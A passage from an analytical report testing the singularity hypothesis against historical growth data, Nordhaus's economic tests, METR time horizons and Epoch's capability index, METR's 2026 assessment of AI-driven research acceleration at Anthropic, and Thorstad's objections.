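Six more years of data have made the mismatch worse. Roodman's power-law curve, which goes to infinity in 2047, rises by more than half between 2019 and 2025, while the world economy grew by about a fifth (own arithmetic). The pandemic accounts for only a few percentage points of the difference. The curve implies current growth of more than 8% a year, but actual growth is a little over 3%.

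### Why growth might have stopped accelerating

Roodman argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth, though he does not read his result as a forecast of infinite output. In Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s, growth settles at a constant rate because Solow assumed that technology and the labour force grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. If societies instead reinvest output in everything, including research and children, growth no longer settles at a constant rate.

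Roodman illustrates this with an economy in which workers, machines, skills and technology all double in a generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest. In the next generation each input triples, and output rises ninefold.

Growth can accelerate in this way even if ideas get harder to find. As in the equation for research, the exponent φ is lower the more existing technology makes the next advance harder. In Roodman's example economy, growth accelerates as long as φ is above −9, because more people and machines make up for the growing difficulty. He adapted Bloom and colleagues' method to his model and estimated that φ is about −3 for the United States, well above that threshold.

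This result depends on population rising with output, which it no longer does. If population is fixed and the rest of the example is unchanged, the threshold moves from −9 to about −1.6 (calculated here from Roodman's stability condition). A φ of −3 is then too low for growth to accelerate. The exact thresholds depend on numbers Roodman chose for illustration, but the example shows how falling birth rates could have ended the acceleration without any change in how research works.

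Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, similarly argues that the same growth theory, combined with the fall in birth rates, accounts for both thousands of years of acceleration and 150 years of constant growth in income per person in the leading economies. This fits the evidence better than Roodman's bare equation. It also implies that acceleration could return if machines were able to do all human work, because output could again buy more labour. The historical record cannot show whether such machines are possible.

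Acceleration could also end in a collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up to his model, simulated output shot up and then fell to almost nothing. He concluded more generally that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and that output might "someday spike or plunge". This is a much weaker claim than the law of accelerating returns, which predicts only acceleration.

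### One industrial acceleration or a longer trend

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, doubts that the record shows a smooth acceleration. He notes that growth was clearly faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, and that almost any model with one big acceleration will reproduce this. A hyperbola also requires growth to have been speeding up already during the thousands of years of farming. To check this, Garfinkel fitted the growth equation only to population figures up to 1700. The range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth.

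He puts little weight even on that result because the data are so poor. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, wrote that they hadn't just pulled their numbers out of the sky, and then added, "Well, not often." As late as the 1970s, experts' estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%, and estimates for the ancient world are bound to be worse.

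Estimates of world population in the year 1 differ enough to change whether growth appears to have accelerated between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Published figures range from about 170 million to over 300 million. The population was roughly 600 million in 1700, and the usual figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million. If the population in the year 1 was 170 million, it had grown about 40-fold over the preceding 10,000 years and then grew about 3.5-fold by 1700. The later rate would have produced a 1,600-fold increase over the earlier period, so growth had sped up enormously. If the population in the year 1 was 300 million, it had grown 75-fold over the earlier period and then doubled by 1700. The later rate would have produced a 60-fold increase over the earlier period, so growth had not sped up (own arithmetic).

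Garfinkel also draws on historians' accounts of how farming and industrial economies differ. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, had few educated people and did hardly any organised research. Industrial societies differ in all these ways. He thinks it plausible that growth shifted from a slow mode to a fast one over a few centuries, helped by one-off events such as the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas. He considers this single shift at least about as plausible as the hyperbola, which he does not claim to have disproved, and he says people may be ignorant about much of the period.

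Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value. Garfinkel mainly targeted the claim that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out hyperbolic growth. Roodman also asked critics to state a full statistical model, including how the errors behave, because otherwise nobody can say how badly a curve fits.

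He is right about the mathematics, which affects how to read Garfinkel's result. A range of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out Kremer's value of 1, but a B of 0.4 fits it as well as zero does. The figures up to 1700 are consistent with both exponential growth and a moderately fast hyperbola. Much of the case for acceleration over the full record therefore rests on the last three centuries, which contain the one shift that both men accept. Roodman granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

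### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson built a model around such episodes in 2000. In his model, world output is a sum of exponentials:

Y = a1·e^(k1·t) + a2·e^(k2·t) + a3·e^(k3·t)

Each term represents a mode of growth based on hunting, farming or industry. The faster-growing terms start out tiny and dominate once they become larger than the slower ones. By Hanson's rough estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth within each mode is exponential, so the model is consistent with the steady growth of recent decades.

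Hanson's model has other weaknesses. It needs six adjustable numbers for the three modes, while a basic hyperbola needs three, and the data for the first two modes are the poor data that Garfinkel criticizes. Taken literally, the model implies that industrial growth already existed among our ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice. Roodman knew of no other economic model like it. Hanson described when the modes took over but did not explain what started them.

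Hanson also used the model to estimate how fast the economy would grow in a fourth mode. Growth sped up more than 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. A similar jump would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months (own arithmetic), and Hanson's own statistical estimate of the new doubling time was a matter of days. This would be at least as dramatic as Roodman's hyperbola, so a history of separate jumps is no reason to expect gradual change in the future. But the estimate is based on only two earlier jumps, which can't show that a third will happen.

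### What an economic singularity would look like

If a new mode were beginning now, it should show up in modern economic statistics, which are far better than estimates of ancient populations. Nordhaus worked out which signs to look for in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defined the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

Cheap computing does not produce such growth by itself, because people still need food and factories still need energy, materials and workers. Its effect depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to everything else. When σ is above 1, the extra quantity outweighs the lower price, so computing takes a growing share of spending. When σ is below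 1, computing's share shrinks even as it improves, and the economy's growth comes to depend on whatever improves most slowly.

Nordhaus applied this first to consumers. If productivity rises at rates h1 and h2 in two industries, the ratio of their shares of spending changes at the rate

(σ − 1)·(h1 − h2)

With a σ of 1.25 and a productivity gap of 10% a year, the fast-improving industry's share of spending rises by 2.5% a year relative to the other's. That industry eventually dominates spending, and the whole economy then grows about as fast as it does.

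The effect is stronger in production, because computers can help to produce more computers. If σ is above 1, information capital (computers, software and the like) gradually takes over from labour. In the end

growth rate = h + s·(Y/K)

where h is the rate at which information capital improves, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Since better capital produces more, Y/K itself rises at the rate h, and the growth rate keeps rising with it. The result is double exponential growth, with no finite-time singularity despite the name. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a σ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* stresses that the economy in this simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

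The model predicts several changes that should be visible well before growth explodes. Nordhaus looked for them in US data.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The opposite, weakly, across 48 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012 | Failed |
| Productivity growth rises | Average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Failed |
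| Capital's share of income rises | Up by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages ever faster | Fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Fell slightly relative to output from 1960 to 2012 | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rose, mainly through software and research | Passed |
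| Wage growth rises | Slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Failed |

Nordhaus extended the trends for the two tests that the economy passed. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, and the trend in information capital would take even longer. He concluded that the singularity was not near. An economics journal published his article of the same title in 2021.

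Even the tests that passed are doubtful. Capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to computers, including higher housing costs and the way statisticians classify the income of the self-employed. The test on information capital depends on what counts as information. Computers, other information-processing equipment and software together made up 1.8% of private capital in 1960, 5.2% in 1990 and 5.3% in 2012 (own arithmetic). Nearly all the increase in information capital's share after 1990 came from other intellectual property, chiefly research and development, which includes work on drugs and aircraft.

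Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of the value of digital products. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three quarters of information technology, so its benefits should appear in the output of other industries. He estimated that free internet services would add only about 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. His estimate for products that consumers pay for contains an arithmetic error. These products were about 2.5% of the economy, so if statisticians understated their improvement by 10% a year, measured growth would be 0.25 points too low, not the 0.025 given in the working paper. That is noticeable next to productivity growth of 1.3%, but it could hide an acceleration only if the error was growing. The tests based on shares of spending and income hardly depend on such errors.

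The tests can detect a gradual approach to the singularity decades ahead, but they can't rule out a sudden one and would give little warning of it. They extend trends from years when computers could replace people in only some tasks. In Nordhaus's terms, a machine that could do nearly any job would raise σ, and past data would then be a poor guide to when the singularity would arrive.

### Repeating the tests during the AI boom

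Nordhaus's data end between 2012 and 2014, before the AI boom. The simplest of his tests are easy to repeat with newer US figures.

Capital's share of income has kept rising. In American business outside farming, income other than pay was about 46% of the total in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947. If it keeps rising at the rate Nordhaus found for that sector, it will reach 80% a little after 2100 (own arithmetic), close to the date he projected.

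Productivity growth has recovered but remains within its historical range, so the economy still fails the productivity test. Output per hour in the same sector grew by about 2% a year from the end of 2019 to 2025, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947. Output per hour is a more lenient measure than Nordhaus's because it includes the effect of extra machinery, which his subtracts. It should therefore be the first to show any boost from AI investment.

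Investment in information technology has changed the most. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. The figure overstates the contribution to American output, because many of the chips and servers were imported and imports don't count towards output. But much of the growth in demand did come from a narrow investment boom.

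The economy had already passed one test, a rising share of information capital, and the AI boom has so far strengthened that result only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips reached $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $240 billion. America's private buildings, equipment and intellectual property are worth more than $60 trillion. Even if all the chips went to the United States, a year's purchases at that rate would equal less than half a per cent of that total, and the chips lose value within a few years. In Nordhaus's model, information capital would have to make up most of total capital before growth became explosive.

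Building data centres could account for this change on its own, even if no one uses them productively. In Nordhaus's model, companies buy more information capital because it is already replacing other inputs, whereas in 2025 and 2026 they have been buying it largely because they expect it to do so later. Investment figures alone can't distinguish between these two reasons.

But construction alone cannot keep growth high for long. If spending on data centres rises from 1% of the economy to 2% in a year, the increase adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing the next year, because growth depends on the increase in spending, not its level (own arithmetic). To add a full point every year, spending would have to reach about 10% of the economy within another eight years, displacing almost all other investment by companies and households.

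Data-centre construction also cannot explain most of the rise in capital's share, which began around 2000. It could even lower productivity, as Nordhaus measures it, at first, because statisticians count a new data centre as an input before its owners have sold much of what it produces. A lasting rise in that measure would therefore be better evidence of an economic singularity than any amount of investment. Nordhaus plotted the measure as a five-year average. To show an acceleration, the average would have to rise clearly above 1.3% a year and keep rising, because the US economy has had good five-year periods before.

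## AI progress and AI's part in AI research

If machines were starting to speed up technology, the effect should appear in AI itself long before it appeared in national accounts. AI laboratories already use their own models to write code and run experiments, so they are closer than anyone else to the loop that Good described. For his hypothesis to hold there, AI must be improving faster than before, and AI's own work must be the cause, since more chips or more researchers could also speed up progress.

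### Capability in hours of human work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. The method comes from Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, the shortest of which take a person a second and the longest 16 hours. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers then fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. It can be written as

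p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon if b is 1 (own arithmetic). Horizons measure how long tasks take a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

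Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought that the pace might have picked up in 2024. METR's revised series of January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were about four months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days (own arithmetic).

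By May 2026 METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. On the curve with b at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on 97%. The two differ clearly only on the longest tasks, with success rates of 50% and 67% on 16-hour tasks. If there were ten 16-hour tasks, chance would typically shift a model's result by about 16 percentage points, nearly as much as the 17-point difference between the models (own arithmetic).

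Software is also the work that AI companies have tried hardest to automate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, but had less robust data for many of the benchmarks.

A fall in the doubling time from seven months to about four is an acceleration, but not yet the continuing acceleration that Kurzweil or Good predicted. As with the long computing records, two straight segments joined around 2024 could describe the data as well as a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. After one year, though, it is only 1.3 times as long as with a constant four-month doubling time, a difference well within the uncertainty for a single model. After two years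 the ratio is 6.5 (own arithmetic), which would be hard to miss if METR had long enough tasks.

Even an infinite time horizon would not necessarily mean an intelligence explosion. A system that completed half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and a reliable human professional might come close to that. The horizon could therefore grow hyperbolically while the underlying skill, such as noticing and correcting mistakes, improved at a steady pace.

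### A faster pace since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of a single set of tasks by combining dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No model has taken all the tests, and old tests become too easy as new ones appear. Epoch AI therefore estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

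where α sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that have taken both old and new tests link the two, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

The index has no natural zero, so percentage growth in its points is meaningless. Progress on it is accelerating only if models gain more points per year than before. Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. An update with data to September 2026 puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On this measure, the pace increased once and then held steady for two years.

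The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* notes that the index and the time horizon sped up at about the same time, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of coding tasks produced the change. It also says the faster pace may be temporary. In 2024 laboratories began training models to reason at length before answering, and a new method of that kind could cause a single step up. Kurzweil would call that a new paradigm replacing an old one, but his law also requires the next paradigm to raise the pace again.

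### A forecast that the wave peaked in 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, concluded instead that the current wave of AI was at its fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. They describe the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of research:

L(t) = a0 + Σ ai / (1 + e^(−(t − mi)/wi))

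For each wave i, ai is the ceiling, mi is the year of fastest growth and wi sets how long the wave lasts. The formula, fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, gives waves centred on 1957, 1993 and 2024. A single logistic curve fitted to the number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023 also has its midpoint in 2024.

Both series end before the predicted peak, so the decline is an extrapolation, as it was for Modis. The fit is excellent, with an R² of 0.9996 compared with 0.945 for a plain exponential. But Jin and colleagues got an R² of 0.9995 with a log-periodic power law, a curve that physicists use to describe financial bubbles and that breaks down at a finite critical date. The two models also practically tied on the Akaike information criterion, with scores of 168.6 and 168.9. This criterion penalises extra parameters much as the Bayesian one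 does. So these data can't distinguish a wave about to fade from growth heading towards a critical date.

Counts for 2025 and 2026 would hardly settle the matter either. The fitted curve falls only from about 96 new well-known systems a year at its peak to 91 a year in mid-2026 (own arithmetic), and ordinary variation could easily hide a drop that small.

The larger problem is that Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers, which are poor measures of capability. If companies release fewer models but each is a bigger improvement, growth in the count slows while AI progress speeds up. Measured by capability, the wave has not slowed since 2024. Epoch AI's index rose at an almost constant rate from 2024 to September 2026, and data from inside one laboratory suggest that its models were improving even faster.

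### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them, so an acceleration may show up late in public models. In the spring of 2026, the evidence for a further speed-up came mainly from one model. Anthropic had fitted a straight line, rising by 13.6 points a year, to its models' scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend (own arithmetic). Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was within about a point of the line, but it was weaker than Mythos, so it couldn't show whether the frontier had sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it too early to tell. He warned that Mythos's high score might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model)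 that Anthropic could not repeat for long.

Much better data came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR staff examine internal records and interview about 15 employees between mid-August and the end of October. The records included scores for three unreleased models whose training had finished since July. The main result, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

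The estimate depends a good deal on which models the calculation includes. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, gave lower figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the one in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added data from newer, unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of estimates from METR's other analyses of the data, and a much lower figure that includes other companies' models.

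| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier years | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, about itself |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anthropic, about itself |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times | METR |
| Same question, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | METR |

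METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A company that is catching up with its competitors can also improve faster than the frontier as a whole. The figure of 1.4 is therefore more relevant to the claim that AI in general is accelerating, although the calculation could not include other companies' unreleased models to the same extent.

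METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement in ordinary work, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its best models. METR added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like acceleration.

Outsiders can't check the result properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam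 McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which may have given it a reason to overstate its acceleration, but its earlier public statement understated it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration.

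Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold by itself. The announcement is therefore partly a company's forecast about its own products, and its later date does not make it stronger evidence than METR's measurements.

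### More computing power or more help from AI

Faster growth in computing power could produce the same bend in the curve without any help from AI. Suppose that a model gains a fixed number of index points whenever its effective computing power doubles, and that effective computing power is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Then

points gained per year = a·(gC + gE)

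where gC and gE are the growth rates of computing power and efficiency, and a is a constant. If a company's training compute grows at a steady rate, gC is constant and the scores rise in a straight line. They bend upwards if gC or gE increases. A company that began to expand its training compute much faster than before would therefore seem to be accelerating, even if its researchers worked exactly as they always had.

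METR was confident that this had not happened at Anthropic, because training compute had not begun to grow faster. If that is right, research must have sped up by more than the headline figure. For example, if growth in training compute used to provide half of the progress and has continued at the same rate, research's contribution has to triple for the total pace to double, and rise by 80% for the total to reach 1.4 times the old pace (own arithmetic).

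Algorithms can improve for reasons other than AI, such as a company hiring more researchers, collecting better data or making a lucky discovery. METR concluded that such factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises METR's view that these factors might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast (own arithmetic).

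Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so that figure deserves less confidence than the measured change of pace. METR's finding about training compute does not show that AI's help is free, because laboratories pay for computing power to run experiments and the AI agents that assist their researchers. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. If each further gain requires a much larger budget for such agents, progress can stay fast only while spending keeps growing.

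Anthropic also publishes the share of its research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reports that this share, as rated by its own models, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The share does not measure how much Claude speeds up the work. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish 1.35 times as fast (this report's calculation). Most of a twofold acceleration would then have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

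METR's interviews support the same conclusion. Employees said that AI sped up research mainly as an assistant. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw signs that it soon might.

A very useful tool could also double the pace of research once, without starting the self-reinforcing loop that Good described. A single comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 can't show whether the gains are growing faster than the difficulty of the problems. The three estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 were published within a few months and cover overlapping data, and METR reached the highest by adding new models, so they don't show a rising trend either. To show a loop, Anthropic would need to improve its models clearly faster in 2027 than in 2026, without a corresponding rise in spending.

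### What programmers gain

Estimates of how much AI helps individual programmers range from a loss of time to a twelvefold gain. The highest come from people's impressions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal polls and interviews. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

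Respondents in a survey by METR (2026) gave more modest answers. Their median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked, but that they worked three times as fast. Value can rise less than speed because programmers can use AI to write tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

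A controlled trial gives reason to distrust even these answers. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software and chose at random which of 246 real tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and its participants knew their projects unusually well, so the result can't be taken as an average for all programmers. But it shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much.

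The AI models in that trial are now old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI seems to speed developers up, but METR considers its follow-up trial an unreliable guide to the size of the gain. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find a comparison group that works without it, and more developers refused to take part this time because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. Those who expect the largest gains are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. And when a developer has several AI agents working at once, it is hard to tell how much time went into each task.

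Records of output don't depend on people's impressions, but estimating productivity from them requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, this increase implies coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

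A simple example shows how eight times the code could mean twice the research. Suppose that research output depends on code K and all other work W:

output = K^s · W^(1−s)

If s, the weight of coding, is one third and W stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. If s is 0.2, output rises by only about 50% (own arithmetic). The gain is smaller in both cases if AI-written code is longer or less useful. If researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, even doubling their output will not double the pace at which models improve.

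Anthropic's earlier evidence also relied on a survey. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The internal benchmark scores in the November assessment are clearly better evidence because they measure the models directly and don't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity.

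### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that AI may reach roughly human intelligence. He disputes the version of the singularity hypothesis in which AI systems then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, considers the possibility of a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

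Thorstad points out that this takes a lot of growth. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Many believers in the Singularity therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim this unusual starts out improbable and so needs very strong evidence. Showing that such growth is possible isn't enough, and neither is a short period of rapid growth, because rapid growth often slows later, as it did for world population.

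He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy catches come first and the rest are warier and swim deeper. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. His other examples include crops and an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of the research behind Moore's law.

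This is a strong objection to the assumption that smarter machines will automatically bring ever faster progress, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Despite that eighteenfold fall, chips are well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the growth equation for machine research, so Thorstad's example is as consistent with an explosion as with a slowdown.

Defenders of the hypothesis can now also point to direct evidence. METR saw no sign that diminishing returns, or limits on algorithms, data or computing power, would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz infers from this and the doubled pace that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its final assessment. A year of continued progress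 is also short compared with the sustained growth that Thorstad says defenders have to show.

Thorstad also asks what it would mean for a machine's intelligence to grow by a large factor, and cites the claim that it has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years. That is how much computing power grows in fifty years if it doubles every two years (own arithmetic), but it is hard to think of a sense in which machines became that much more intelligent. The same problem applies to the time horizon on a smaller scale. In METR's series it rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, a factor of more than 270 (own arithmetic), but few people would call Mythos 270 times as intelligent as GPT-4. Anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow by orders of magnitude has to say which quantity will grow, and why a thousandfold increase in it would leave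 people as far behind machines as mice are behind people.

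## The spread of intelligence in evolution and in the universe

Kurzweil extends his law well beyond machines. He claims that evolution tends towards greater intelligence, and that intelligence, once it has technology, spreads through the matter around it. Fossils provide evidence about the first claim, and infrared telescope observations provide evidence about the second.

### Kurzweil's inference from a silent sky

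Until shortly before he wrote his 2001 essay, Kurzweil shared the assumption behind SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. There are so many stars that the universe should contain many technological species, even if very few planets have one. He then applied his own law to these species and estimated that a civilisation with radio as powerful as ours needs one century, or two at most, to reach what SETI researchers call Type II, with transmitters of at least 10^25 watts. Independent civilisations would probably have arisen millions of years apart, so if there were millions of them, many would have passed that stage long ago. Because nobody has noticed any, he concluded that humanity is probably "in the lead".

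Kurzweil considered the possibility that older civilisations are hiding, but found it odd that all of them would make the same choice. He repeated the argument in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he calls the last stage of cosmic history "The Universe Wakes Up". In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he added that if there are ways around the speed of light, our intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years, though he called this a conjecture.

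The forecast for our own civilisation can already be roughly checked. In 2001 people used about 13 trillion watts. Reaching 10^25 watts would take about 40 doublings, or one every five years over two centuries. World energy use has grown by only about half since 2001, less than one doubling (own arithmetic). Kurzweil could reply that most of the growth will come after machines overtake people, but energy use so far does not suggest this.

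### Brain size in the fossil record

Nobody can give a fossil an intelligence test, so researchers measure the space inside its skull. Large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever. Harry Jerison, who studied fossil brains, therefore compared each brain with the size expected for the animal's weight. The result is the encephalization quotient:

EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

E is brain weight and P is body weight, both in grams. The constant 0.12 sets the EQ of the average living mammal to 1. A 65 kg mammal would have an expected brain weight of about 194 grams, so a 65 kg person with a 1,350-gram brain has an EQ of about 7 (own arithmetic). Some researchers use an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3, which changes the comparison between two animals by a factor of 1.8 when one is a thousand times heavier than the other (own arithmetic).

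The highest EQ on Earth has risen over time. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Fermi's Paradox, again*, Robin Hanson cited Jerison and a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell as evidence that relative brain size has risen fairly steadily among mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out. Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for aliens in 1960, went much further, arguing from such data that mass extinctions favour cleverer animals and that life will produce many intelligent species given enough time.

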